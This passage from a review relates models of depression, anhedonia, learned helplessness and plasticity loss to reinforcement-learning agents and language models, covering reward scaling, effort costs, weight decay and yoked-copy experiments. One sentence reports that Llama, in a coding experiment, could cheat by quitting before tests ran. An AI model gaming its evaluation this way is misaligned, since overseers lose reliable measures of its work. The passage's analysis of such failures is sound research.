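Halahakoon, Kieslich and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Processing Behavior in Depressed Participants Relative to Healthy Volunteers*, combined 48 studies of 1,767 depressed and 1,387 healthy people. On average, the depressed groups responded less to reward by 0.35 standard deviations, but the gap depended on the type of task:

| Type of task | Studies | Gap in standard deviations |
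|---|---|---|
| Guessing with unequal rewards, as in the mouth task | 6 | 0.64 |
| Learning from feedback | 20 | 0.35 |
| Choosing between options with stated rewards and costs | 9 | 0.31 |
| Responding faster for a reward | 12 | 0.08 (not significant) |

The largest gap was in tasks like the one that Huys and colleagues analysed, which is consistent with a lower ρ. However, among the 18 studies that reported anhedonia scores, the gap was no larger where patients had more anhedonia. The studies also averaged only 33 people per group, and reliably detecting the overall effect would take about 133. Halahakoon and colleagues found signs of publication bias, so the true gap may be smaller.

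Later results have been inconsistent. In *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change*, depressed people with more anhedonia had a lower learning rate and a higher sensitivity to outcomes, the reverse of what Huys and colleagues found. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* found no impairment when people chose repeatedly between three options. Brain scan results are more consistent. *Great Expectations* notes that three meta-analyses found a weaker response to reward in the striatum, but those analyses did not estimate the size of the difference and left out null results.

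Depression therefore seems to reduce the effect of reward on choice, at least in some tasks. The evidence that low ρ causes anhedonia in particular is much weaker.

### When the work costs too much

A person may value a reward normally and still not think it worth the effort. *Worth the 'EEfRT'?* (Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues, 2009) introduced a task to measure this and tried it on 61 students. As *When effort pays off* describes it, the easy option takes 30 button presses with the index finger of the preferred hand. The hard option takes 100 presses with the little finger of the other hand, and pays more. Before choosing, people see how likely they are to be paid.

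In a later study, depressed patients chose the hard option less often than healthy people. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* adds that the size and probability of the reward also influenced them less. But the hard option always paid more in this task, so a patient might have avoided it because they valued the money less or minded the pressing more.

Valton, Mkrtchian and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression*, varied reward and effort separately. People could accept or refuse offers of 3, 6, 9 or 12 apples, which counted as points, for squeezing a handle at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their maximum strength. Of the 70 models the researchers compared, the best gave each offer a value of this form:

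Value of accepting = K + ρR − cost(E)

R is the number of apples and E is the effort, with each added unit of effort putting people off more than the last. K is the willingness to accept an offer regardless of its reward or effort. A low ρ makes people care less about the difference between 3 apples and 12, while a low K lowers their willingness to accept every offer by the same amount.

Valton and colleagues found a lower K in people with current or past depression, rather than the low ρ or high cost of effort they had expected. K was about 0.4 standard deviations lower in the 41 depressed people and the 46 who had recovered than in 93 people who had never been depressed. None of them was taking medication. The currently depressed people alone did not differ clearly from the healthy people with no family history of depression, so this result needs repeating. It also conflicts with an earlier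 study, described in *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us*, in which patients in remission were more sensitive to effort than healthy people.

Valton and colleagues suggest that a low K could reflect a lack of confidence, since people who expect to fail have less reason to try. The task scaled the required effort to each person's strength, and the groups succeeded equally often, so any such pessimism would have been mistaken.

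Research on anhedonia in people without a diagnosis is just as mixed. *Objective measures of reward sensitivity and motivation* found that people with high and low anhedonia both used more force for larger rewards. In contrast, *Inefficient integration between effort and reward in anhedonia* found that young people with anhedonia were worse at weighing reward against effort.

### Turning down a language model's reward

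An engineer can lower ρ in an artificial agent by multiplying every reward by a number below 1. The effect depends on what else the training includes. In REINFORCE, the multiplier scales both the return, G, and the baseline, b:

θ ← θ + αρ(G − b) ∇ log π(a | s; θ)

A low ρ is therefore equivalent to a low learning rate here. In the earlier example, where one update raised a correct answer's probability from 20% to 32%, ρ = 0.25 would raise it only to 23%. But learning would not level off early, so with enough training the model would still learn to give the correct answer almost every time.

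A lasting effect needs something for the reward to compete with. When developers train language models, they often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before that stage of training. The training then tries to maximise:

ρ × average reward − λ × average of ln(π/π_ref)

Here π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability under the reference model, and λ is the strength of the penalty. (Researchers usually write the penalty as β, which already stands for the inverse temperature here.) At the best policy, ρr − λ ln(π/π_ref) must be the same for every answer, because otherwise the model could do better by shifting probability from one answer to another. The probability of each answer is therefore proportional to:

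π_ref × exp(ρr/λ)

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and λ is 0.5. The trained model gives the better answer 88% of the time with ρ = 1, but only 62% of the time with ρ = 0.25, however long the training lasts. This lower ceiling corresponds to the low plateau in the model of Huys and colleagues.

It has the same ambiguity. Keeping ρ at 1 and raising the penalty λ from 0.5 to 2 also gives 62%, because the result depends only on the ratio ρ/λ. An outsider who saw only the answers could not tell a weak reward from a strong penalty, but the developers could check both numbers in their settings.

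### Why rescaling can have no effect

The usual form of group relative policy optimization removes the scale of the rewards altogether. After subtracting the group's average, it divides each result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose a model gives four answers and only one earns a reward of 1:

| Rewards | Average | Spread | Result for the rewarded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
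| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = 1.73 |
| 0.25, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0625 | 0.108 | 0.1875 ÷ 0.108 = 1.73 |

The update is the same in both cases. A penalty for leaving the reference model makes no difference if the training program adds it after the division, as this method normally does. Multiplying all the rewards by the same number therefore cannot cause anhedonia in a model trained this way. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to the spread to avoid dividing by zero, so extremely small rewards would be an exception.)

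One reason a model can look indifferent to reward is that a group of answers with equal rewards produces no update. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and gives eight answers per group, all eight will fail in 92% of groups. It will learn very little from that problem, although it may learn quickly from a problem it solves half the time, where fewer than 1% of groups have equal rewards. Sampling more answers per group would show that it responds normally to reward, because with 64 answers, the share of groups in which every answer fails falls to 53%.

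Another reason is a penalty for length, which developers may add to save computing time. Suppose a long, correct answer earns 1 point for being correct and loses 0.3 for its length, while a short, wrong answer scores 0, so the long answer leads by 0.7. If developers cut the reward for correctness to 0.25 but keep the same penalty, the long answer scores −0.05 and training favours the short, wrong one. Dividing by the spread of the scores makes this worse, because a gap of 0.05 then produces as large an update as a gap of 0.7. The fault is in the balance between reward and effort, much as in Treadway and Zald's account.

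### Agents that give up early

An agent that quits a long task early may look anhedonic, but several different faults could cause this. Suppose an agent has 20 steps left, each step costs 0.01 points, and it has a 50% chance of earning 1 point at the end. Quitting is worth 0, so the agent should carry on if the expected reward exceeds the cost:

| Agent | Value of carrying on | Decision |
|---|---|---|
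| Healthy | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | Carries on |
| Low reward sensitivity (ρ = 0.25) | 0.125 − 0.20 = −0.075 | Quits |
| High cost of effort (0.03 a step) | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 | Quits |
| Expects only a 15% chance of success | 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05 | Quits |
| Short time horizon (γ = 0.9) | 0.06 − 0.09 = −0.03 | Quits |
| General reluctance (K = −0.6) | 0.50 − 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.30 | Quits |

Removing the penalty for each step would identify the generally reluctant agent, because only that agent would still quit. Offering a larger reward would not identify the fault, since a large enough reward would keep any of these agents going. To distinguish the remaining agents, an evaluator could vary reward, effort and delay independently, as Valton and colleagues did with reward and effort. Changes in reward would have little effect on an agent with a low ρ, while changes in effort would have an unusually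 large effect on one that weights effort heavily.

Pessimism is the hardest to tell from low reward sensitivity, because the agent's decision depends on its estimated chance of success multiplied by ρ. The evaluator could ask the agent to estimate its chance of success before it starts and compare the estimate with its past success rate. The evaluator could also reward a simple action by lottery with stated odds, so that the agent's opinion of its own ability does not matter.

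An agent may also quit because it responds strongly to reward. In Jose and Stastny's coding experiment, Llama could cheat by quitting before the tests ran. A deployed language model may also stop early because its training favoured short answers, or because it misclassifies the task as finished. Neither cause would show that the reward for finishing had too little effect on the model.

### Shrinking an agent's connections

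Chalmers, Duarte and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated synapse loss induces depression-like behaviors in deep reinforcement learning*, tried to produce anhedonia by damaging an agent's network, leaving its reward alone. People with depression tend to have fewer dendritic spines, the small protrusions through which neurons connect, in the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus. Chalmers and colleagues imitated this loss with weight decay, which shrinks every connection a little at each update:

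w ← w − α(∂δ²/∂w + kw)

Here w is the strength of a connection, δ is the prediction error, and k sets the rate of decay. The first term in the brackets is ordinary learning. The second pulls each connection towards zero and affects the strongest ones most.

The agent moved around a small room and could see only part of it. Reaching a fixed goal earned a large reward and ended the episode. The agent could collect smaller bonuses on the way, and it lost points if it touched a hazard. Its network was tiny, with a single hidden layer of ten artificial neurons. The researchers ran each condition 20 times and looked for four symptoms:

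- **Anhedonia:** Healthy agents collected almost two bonuses per episode, while damaged ones usually collected only one. When a bonus was one extra step away, damaged agents slightly preferred to skip it.
- **Impatience:** Damaged agents valued distant rewards less, although every agent had the same discount factor setting.
- **Avoidance:** Healthy agents were reluctant to move forward only when they were right next to a hazard. Damaged agents became reluctant two positions earlier.
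- **Exploration:** The damaged agents' values implied less consistent choices, judged by how far their choice probabilities differed from those of healthy agents.

Chalmers and colleagues compared weight decay with simulations of four other theories of depression. In these, they cut the prediction error to a tenth, doubled punishments while halving rewards, lowered the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5, or made choices more random. None of the four produced all four symptoms, and only weight decay produced anhedonia and avoidance by their criteria.

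However, the four symptoms are not independent. Weight decay lowered the agent's values overall, and the researchers measured exploration by applying the softmax rule to those values. Smaller values differ less between actions, which makes choices under the softmax rule more random. The exploration result may therefore largely reflect the low values.

The comparison also left out the theory that Huys and colleagues favour, a uniformly lower ρ. Apart from occasional random moves, most of these agents took the action with the highest value, so a lower ρ should not have changed their preferences. If collecting a bonus is worth 0.91 and skipping it 0.81, multiplying both by 0.25 gives 0.23 and 0.20, and the agent still collects it. Low reward sensitivity cannot explain why the damaged agents preferred to skip the bonus. Schulz and Scheuber consider the comparison inconclusive for a different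 reason: Chalmers and colleagues counted symptoms afterwards without first working out what each theory predicted.

### Lost capacity or weaker connections

Chalmers and colleagues think the damaged network has room for only a simple strategy. Damaged agents still reached the goal in every episode, and they learned to do so faster than healthy ones. When the researchers removed the bonuses and hazards, the damaged agents did slightly better than the healthy ones. Most neurons in the damaged agents responded to how close the goal was, which left little of the network for anything else. By analogy, a depressed person might still manage to go to work but lose interest in hobbies and friends.

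Two findings make this explanation less certain. Deleting connections at random also reduces a network's capacity, but it did not produce the same range of symptoms. And a small amount of weight decay improved performance. Having fewer connections can help even much larger agents; in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), large networks with many connections missing kept their ability to learn, while comparable fully connected ones lost it. A direct test of capacity would be to give an agent fewer neurons and no weight decay. If lost capacity causes the symptoms, this agent should have them too.

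When Chalmers and colleagues stopped the weight decay, the agent's rewards first fell, then slowly returned to their old level as it relearned the task. They point out that an agent left in an empty room would not have recovered, because it would have had nothing to relearn from. They suggest that a patient's experiences just after a treatment that restores connections could likewise affect recovery.

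Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, has since induced depression and six other disorders in a single type of agent, with a separate adjustable setting for each disorder and symptom measures chosen in advance. To compare the theories of anhedonia, researchers could test an agent with low reward sensitivity, one with costly effort and one with weight decay in the same room, varying the size of the bonus and the length of the detour separately. The agents would need to choose by the softmax rule, since a low ρ would otherwise not affect which action they chose.

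## Learning rates, learned helplessness and the loss of ability to learn

An agent with normal reward sensitivity can still undervalue a reward if it learns more from disappointments than from good surprises. The usual learning rule has a single learning rate, α, for both. A common extension uses one rate, a, when the prediction error is positive and another, b, when it is negative:

V ← V + a(r − V) if r is greater than V

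V ← V + b(r − V) if r is less than V

### Where unequal rates settle

Suppose a slot machine pays 1 with probability p and otherwise pays nothing. A win raises V by a(1 − V), and a loss lowers it by bV. The value stops drifting when the average rise equals the average fall:

ap(1 − V) = b(1 − p)V

Solving for V gives the resting value:

V = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

If the two rates are equal, they cancel and V settles at p, the correct value. With p = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, it settles at 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.15) = 0.25. Individual wins and losses still move V up and down, but its average stays at half of p however long the agent plays.

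| Chance of a win | Equal rates | Pessimist (a = 0.1, b = 0.3) | Optimist (a = 0.3, b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pessimist values a guaranteed reward correctly, because the reward is never less than it expects. An agent with its reward sensitivity halved would value the guaranteed reward at 0.5 and the 50% machine at 0.25, so testing a guaranteed reward separates the two faults. Choices between the slot machines would reveal much less, since all three agents rank them in the right order. The pessimist makes mistakes when it compares a gamble with a guaranteed reward, and would take a guaranteed 0.3 over a machine worth 0.5.

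### Learning from punishment in patients

A high b could explain why people with anxiety or depression dwell on bad outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* (Pike and Robinson, 2022) combined 27 studies of 3,085 people, 1,242 of them patients. Only 14 of the studies estimated separate learning rates for reward and punishment, and a conventional meta-analysis of those 14 found no significant difference between patients and controls in either rate.

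Pike and Robinson then used the model that each study had fitted to each person to simulate that person's choices on five standard tasks. They fitted the same set of models to all the simulated choices, so that every study contributed to every estimate. With this new method, patients had an estimated punishment learning rate 0.107 standard deviations higher than healthy people and a reward learning rate 0.021 lower.

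The difference in punishment learning is tiny. If the rates follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen healthy person about 53% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, 0.107 to 0.108, is too narrow because the analysis treated millions of simulated choices as data. A new set of patients could easily give a figure outside that range.

Faster learning from punishment also appears outside mood disorders. *Reward and punishment learning among people with a lifetime history of anxiety* found it in people who had had anxiety, *Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive flexibility* found it in both OCD and stimulant addiction, and the review *Computational Perspectives on Cognition in Anorexia Nervosa* describes three studies that suggest it in anorexia. It might be a general feature of being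 unwell, or an effect of how researchers fit the models. *Individuals with anxiety and depression use atypical decision strategies* argues for the second explanation in some cases, because a person who prefers a simpler strategy can look like someone with an unusual learning rate.

A single fixed learning rate may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a learner should give more weight to the latest result when the odds keep changing than when they are stable. *Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology* found that people with more of the symptoms shared by anxiety and depression made less of this adjustment. Their average rate could be normal and still be too low when the odds are changing and too high when they are stable.

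"Punishment learning rate" also means different things in different models. Liebenow and colleagues favour a model with separate systems for gains and harms. When an expected gain doesn't arrive, the gain system records a zero and updates at its usual rate, so its estimate settles at the true average. A high punishment learning rate in this model makes a person learn quickly about harms, without the permanent pessimism that a high b causes.

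### Unequal learning in language models

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) fitted the two learning rates to Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model. Claude visited four imaginary casinos 24 times each and chose between two slot machines on every visit, with its earlier results listed in the prompt. Over 50 runs, its learning rate was 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones. A learner with those rates would, on average, value a machine that pays out a quarter of the time at 0.74. Claude's choices still improved over time, which is possible because unequal rates don't change how the machines rank. People playing the same game showed a similar but weaker bias.

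Two variations suggest that Claude gave extra weight to evidence that its own choice was right, rather than to good news in general. When the prompt also showed what the other machine would have paid, Claude learned more from bad news about that machine than from good news. When the prompt said that someone else had chosen the machine, the bias disappeared. Schubert and colleagues found the same pattern in networks they had trained specifically to earn as much as possible in such games, so the bias may be a good strategy rather than a fault.

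An agent that tends to repeat its last choice whatever the outcome, a trait called stickiness, would also seem to ignore its losses. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) fitted a model with a single learning rate and found low rates, from 0.09 to 0.22, when the options were equally good. The language models settled on one option and stuck to it. Fitting the same choices with a model that includes both stickiness and different learning rates for gains and losses would help show which of these traits language models have.

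Other tasks show the opposite bias. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answer. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), models raised their estimate of a patient's risk after bad news by more than they lowered it after equally strong good news. For moderate and strong evidence, this difference remained after adjusting for how much room each estimate had to rise or fall.

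A prompt can also shift the balance. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) found that a model prompted to be angry adapted less to losing decks of cards when the feedback was ambiguous. The direction depends so much on the task and the wording that language models probably don't carry a fixed pair of learning rates between conversations, and their unequal learning is better described as an in-context state.

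Lasting pessimism in a model's forecasts would not show that it learns unequally from good and bad outcomes. *OptimismBench* (2026) asked 16 models to judge the chances of matched good and bad outcomes. Fourteen leaned towards the good outcomes, while two of Anthropic's models leaned slightly towards the bad ones. The models had no results to learn from during the test, so any bias came from their weights or the prompt.

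### Networks that can no longer learn

A poorly chosen learning rate is easy to change, but some networks learn badly at every learning rate. Researchers call a network's ability to learn from new data its plasticity. Losing plasticity is different from forgetting, in which a network loses old skills but may still learn new ones.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that too much training on early experience can cause lasting damage. They let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, then updated its network 100,000 times on those steps alone. The robot had still not recovered after almost a million more steps of normal training.

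In a second experiment, they trained a robot with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. When they gave its recorded experience to a new network, that network quickly learned to run almost as well as possible. The failed robot had gathered good enough data but could not learn from it. Schulz and Dayan's child who never waits, by contrast, could learn from the experience of waiting but lacks it.

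To counter the bias toward early experience, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset the last layers of the network and let it relearn from its stored experience. This raised a summary score across 26 Atari games from 0.38 to 0.48. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) suggested that the bias might result from lost plasticity.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that networks can lose the ability to learn without such extreme early training. The researchers gave image-recognition networks a long series of equally difficult tasks, such as telling cats from houses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, a much simpler type, or worse, at every learning rate the researchers tried.

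They also trained a simulated ant to walk with proximal policy optimization. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although nothing in its surroundings had changed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode, and most of the units in its network had become almost inactive.

One remedy was to penalise large connection strengths. This is closely related to weight decay, which helped Chalmers and colleagues' agents in small amounts but harmed them in large ones. In the ant, the penalty slowed the decline but made the connections too weak for the ant to commit to a good way of walking. Dohare and colleagues got better results by also resetting a few little-used units at a time.

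Large language models lose plasticity too, but more slowly. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens. The models learned eight languages in rotation. After each rotation, the researchers trained a copy on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy. At first, practice with other languages helped most of the models to learn Vietnamese. Eventually, every model began to learn it more slowly. The decline began later in larger models, roughly according to:

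T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

Here T is the number of 5-billion-token training blocks before the decline begins, and P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore multiplies T by about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the full formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, though this is an extrapolation from much smaller models. The effects were also small, usually a few per cent or less. Mixing all the languages together did not prevent the decline in the three small models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested this way.

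Lost plasticity can also cause trouble when developers move from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, training one version for 2 passes through the examples and another for 32. The overtrained version scored slightly higher before reinforcement learning (15.8% against 15.2%) but improved much less during it, so a developer who chose between them by that score would have chosen the worse one to train further.

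The overtrained model may have lacked variety in its answers as well as plasticity. It was almost certain of every word, so its answers to the same problem may often have earned equal rewards and given it little to learn from. This cannot fully explain its poor learning, because its gradients were larger than the other version's, yet its weights moved less. Liu and colleagues restored much of its ability to learn by averaging its weights with those of the original model and resetting the neurons most responsible for its overconfidence.

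*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that reinforcement learning disproportionately strengthens a language model's answers to problems it could already solve, and can reduce the total number of problems the model can solve. This resembles the early-experience bias, since early success determines what the model learns later.

Lost plasticity is not on the earlier list of six fault sites, because it can occur even when the reward, the learning rate and the experience are all sound. An engineer could test for it by training the suspect network and a fresh one on the same new data, each at several learning rates. If the suspect network matches the fresh one at a higher rate, its old rate was too low, but if it lags at every rate, it has lost plasticity. A deployed model with fixed weights would show no sign of the problem until its developers tried to train it again.

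### The dogs that did not jump

Psychologists studied the loss of the ability to learn in animals long before anyone measured it in networks. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, strapped dogs into a harness and gave them 64 electric shocks. Eight dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Another eight, "yoked" to the first group, received shocks of the same average length, but pressing their panels did nothing. A third group of eight received no shocks in the harness.

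A day later, each dog had ten chances to escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. Six of the eight yoked dogs failed at least nine times, compared with one of the untreated dogs and none of the dogs that had been able to end their shocks. Both shocked groups had received the same amount of shock, so the shocks alone did not explain the failure. A week later, five of the six yoked dogs that had failed still did not escape in any of ten trials.

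Seligman and Maier proposed that the yoked dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. In their theory, an animal has no control over an outcome that is equally likely whether or not it acts. An animal that has learned this expects it to be true elsewhere, so it has less reason to try and finds it harder to learn that a new action works. Researchers soon applied this theory, called learned helplessness, to people. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that volunteers who had faced inescapable noise or unsolvable problems did worse on later, solvable tasks.

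Any reinforcement-learning agent would stop trying in the yoked dogs' position. Suppose relief is worth 1 and comes half the time whether or not the agent presses a panel, and each press carries a penalty of 0.2. Pressing is then worth 0.3 and resting 0.5. Resting is the right choice, so it does not show that the agent has become worse at learning. Stronger evidence of a learning problem is that some yoked dogs jumped the barrier and ended the shock, then went back to enduring it on later trials.

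### Control as the thing learned

Maier and Seligman later reversed their theory. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) explains that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock and does not have to be learned. Shock strongly activates serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a part of the brainstem, and this activation makes an animal fearful and less likely to escape. An animal that can end the shock learns that it has control. Its medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, detects that control and quiets the serotonin neurons.

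Two experiments with rats support the newer theory. In one, researchers silenced the prefrontal region while rats learned to end shocks by turning a wheel. These rats learned as well as other rats did, but later were as passive as rats that had never had control. In the other, researchers activated the region in rats that could not end their shocks, and these rats later escaped normally. Protection therefore depended on the brain's response to control rather than on control itself.

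Rats that had control over shocks in adolescence were still protected from the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later, as adults. But control did not protect female rats, even though they learned to turn the wheel as well as males did. Females relied on the brain's habit system, whereas males used the goal-directed one. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex, females used the goal-directed system and gained the protection.

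Some researchers dispute that lack of control causes learned helplessness. *Dissociation in Effective Treatment and Behavioral Phenotype* cites evidence that the harm comes from the shocks being unpredictable. An animal that ends a shock itself also knows when it will end, so the original experiment did not separate control from predictability.

### Two copies of one model

Another weakness of experiments with yoked animals is that the two animals in a pair are different individuals. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) avoided this by using identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The copies, which had already learned to answer B and then A, played a game in which they answered A or B twice. For one copy, B and then A had a 90% chance of earning a reward of 1, and any other sequence had a 10% chance. The yoked copy received the same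 rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Starting with B carried a penalty of 0.2 for both copies, to imitate the effort of pressing a panel.

Each copy played 512 games and updated its weights 64 times. The yoked copies came to avoid the penalized answer, much as the yoked dogs stopped pressing. They answered A twice in 58% of games, compared with less than 1% for the copies with control. Schulz then cleared the prompt and reset the training program, so any remaining effect had to come from the weights. Each copy then learned a new version of the game with different letters, once for each of the four possible sequences.

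The copies with control learned faster in all eight pairs. Schulz measured how far each copy's expected reward, minus costs, rose above its starting level, averaged over the new training. The copies with control gained 4.02 percentage points more than their yoked twins. On two of the four sequences, they started behind but had overtaken their twins by the fourth update. Both kinds of copy reached about the same level after 16 updates, so control affected how fast they learned but not how well they eventually did. In a model about three times the size, the copies with control gained 3.90 points more than their twins.

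To find out whether control had helped or its absence had harmed, Schulz added reference copies that received no rewards during the first game. He ran all three kinds from eight new starting models:

| Comparison | Difference in gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Control and yoked | 3.24 points | 2.38 to 4.09 |
| Control and unrewarded | 3.81 points | 3.29 to 4.34 |
| Yoked and unrewarded | 0.56 points | −0.22 to 1.50 |

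The yoked copies had become passive in the first game, but they learned the next one about as fast as the unrewarded copies did.

### Control or consistent practice

Control also changed what the copies practised, because copies with control gave the rewarded sequence in 99% of games. Schulz trained further copies to imitate those answers without rewards. These imitating copies gained 3.35 points more than the unrewarded copies, close to the 3.81-point advantage of copies with control. Most of the benefit of control in this experiment could therefore have come from practising those answers.

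The second experiment removed this difference by fixing the answers in advance. Both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same answers in the same order, with two rewards for every eight games. One copy's rewards always followed the sequence B, A, while the other's were given in games chosen without regard to the answers. Both then learned a new task with three options and three answers in a row. The copy whose rewards had depended on its answers gained 8.67 points more on average and learned faster in every pair.

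This is good evidence that the link between answers and rewards matters, but it does not show that the benefit comes specifically from control. Every update pushed one copy towards the same sequence, while the other copy was pushed towards different sequences at random. The imitating copies in the first experiment were also pushed consistently, and they learned quickly without any control over rewards. Schulz leaves open whether consistent training would be enough. An experiment could settle this by training one copy to imitate the same sequence every time and the other to imitate sequences that vary at random, without rewarding either.

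The second experiment also had no unrewarded reference copies in its main comparison, so some of its larger gap could be harm from random rewards. The first experiment would not have detected that harm if it appears only under different conditions.

Schulz found the source of the advantage by building a simplified mathematical version of each copy from its weights, which predicted how the copy's answers would change during the new training. Swapping the two copies' starting answers made little difference to which one learned faster, but swapping the part that describes how their answers respond to an update reversed the advantage. Control had therefore changed the weights in a lasting way, so that the same training at the same learning rate moved the model by a different amount.

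### Which theory the copies support

The first experiment favours the newer theory of helplessness over the original. If learning that actions don't matter impairs later learning, the yoked copies should have fallen behind the unrewarded ones, but they did not. The difference between the yoked copies and the copies with control came from what the copies with control had learned.

The match with the newer theory is only partial. In that theory, control brings an animal back to normal by protecting it from the effects of shock. Schulz's copies received no shocks, and control made them faster than copies that had received no rewards. Schulz regards this as a separate effect that animals might or might not share. One test in *Learned helplessness in the rat* (1975) does resemble his result. Untreated rats failed to escape just as rats given inescapable shocks did, so lacking control had not made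 the shocked rats any worse.

A two-choice game cannot show much about how large language models respond to real training. Schulz updated only part of the last four layers of two small models, and rewarded a rule they already followed. The first game was also short. Dohare and colleagues' image-recognition networks lost their plasticity only after many tasks, so harm from random rewards might appear only after much longer training.

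If the result carries over, an unreliable grader could slow a model's later learning as well as its current learning. Schulz proposes testing this during ordinary post-training by randomly reassigning rewards for a growing share of prompts. Developers could also adapt the experiment on adolescent rats. They would train one copy of a model on rewards it can control before a long period of random rewards, train a second copy only on the random rewards, and test whether early control protected the first copy's ability to learn.

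## Seven disorders induced and treated in one simulated agent

The results described so far are hard to compare because the experiments used different agents, tasks and measures. In a July 2026 study, Prasad induced seven disorders in one kind of agent by changing a single setting for each, then tried to treat them. The treatment results are the most useful because correcting the faulty reward restored normal behaviour in only some of the agents.

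### One agent, seven settings

The agent explores small grid worlds, some of which contain lava or moving obstacles. It sees a 7 × 7 patch of squares and can turn left, turn right or step forward. It learns by proximal policy optimization, with a second network, called a critic, that estimates values.

At every step, the program also calculates six "appraisals", numbers between 0 and 1 based on a theory that emotions come from judging events against one's goals. The critic receives all six. The most important here is coping potential, the share of known threats outside the agent's view, which falls when lava comes into sight.

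| Disorder | Setting changed | Main measure reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Penalty when threats are in view | Choice of a risky route to a larger reward |
| Mania | Penalty when threats are out of view | Share of episodes ending in death |
| Compulsive checking | Bonus for returning to a checkpoint | Rate of checking |
| Depression | Cost for each step forward | Share of actions that move forward |
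| Impulsivity | Lower discount factor | Choice of a small, near reward |
| Addiction | Bonus for being on a drug tile | Share of time on the tile |
| Post-traumatic stress (PTSD) | Shock on the short route to the goal | Distance from the shock tile |

Prasad fixed the measures before running the experiments, to avoid deciding afterwards that some odd behaviour looked like a disorder. Mania is an exception, because its planned measures were risky choices and distance from threats, but its main result is the death rate.

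Each setting had four doses. For each dose, Prasad trained ten agents (30 for anxiety) from different random seeds and tested each one for 40 episodes. The four controls were an ordinary agent, an agent whose critic received random numbers instead of appraisals, an agent with a bonus for novelty, and an agent with appraisals but no change to its reward.

### Higher doses, stronger symptoms

| Measure | Ordinary agent | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
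|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety: risky route | 73% | 43% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Mania: deaths | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26% | 70% |
| Checking rate | 0% | 0% | 16% | 26% | 29% |
| Depression: forward moves | 81% | 73% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Addiction: time on drug tile | 0% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 76% |

Prasad describes every response as graded, but depression and addiction seem more all-or-nothing. The lowest dose of anxiety may have had no effect. Agents at that dose took the risky route 43% of the time, compared with 53% for agents with appraisals and no penalty, a difference within the margin of error.

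The controls resembled the disorders more than the study suggests. In one lava world, the agents with a novelty bonus had a checking rate of 14%, close to the rate at the second dose of the checking disorder. They reached the goal only 6% of the time because they kept exploring into the lava, and they would look manic if judged by deaths.

Prasad also planned to analyse symptoms only in agents that reached the goal at least half the time. The severe results for depression and mania must include agents that fell below this threshold, because an agent that never steps forward can't reach a goal, and agents that die in 70% of episodes on average can't all succeed in half of them.

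In a further, more convincing test of anxiety, Prasad kept the penalty the same size but shuffled it between situations, made it random or tied it to a different appraisal. The agents then took the risky route at least 80% of the time. A penalty causes avoidance only if the agent can escape it by staying away from threats.

### Repairing the model of checking

The first model of checking failed. Prasad penalised agents for being uncertain, expecting them to check more, but they checked less. The program measured certainty by how strongly the policy favoured one action, so decisive agents were penalised less.

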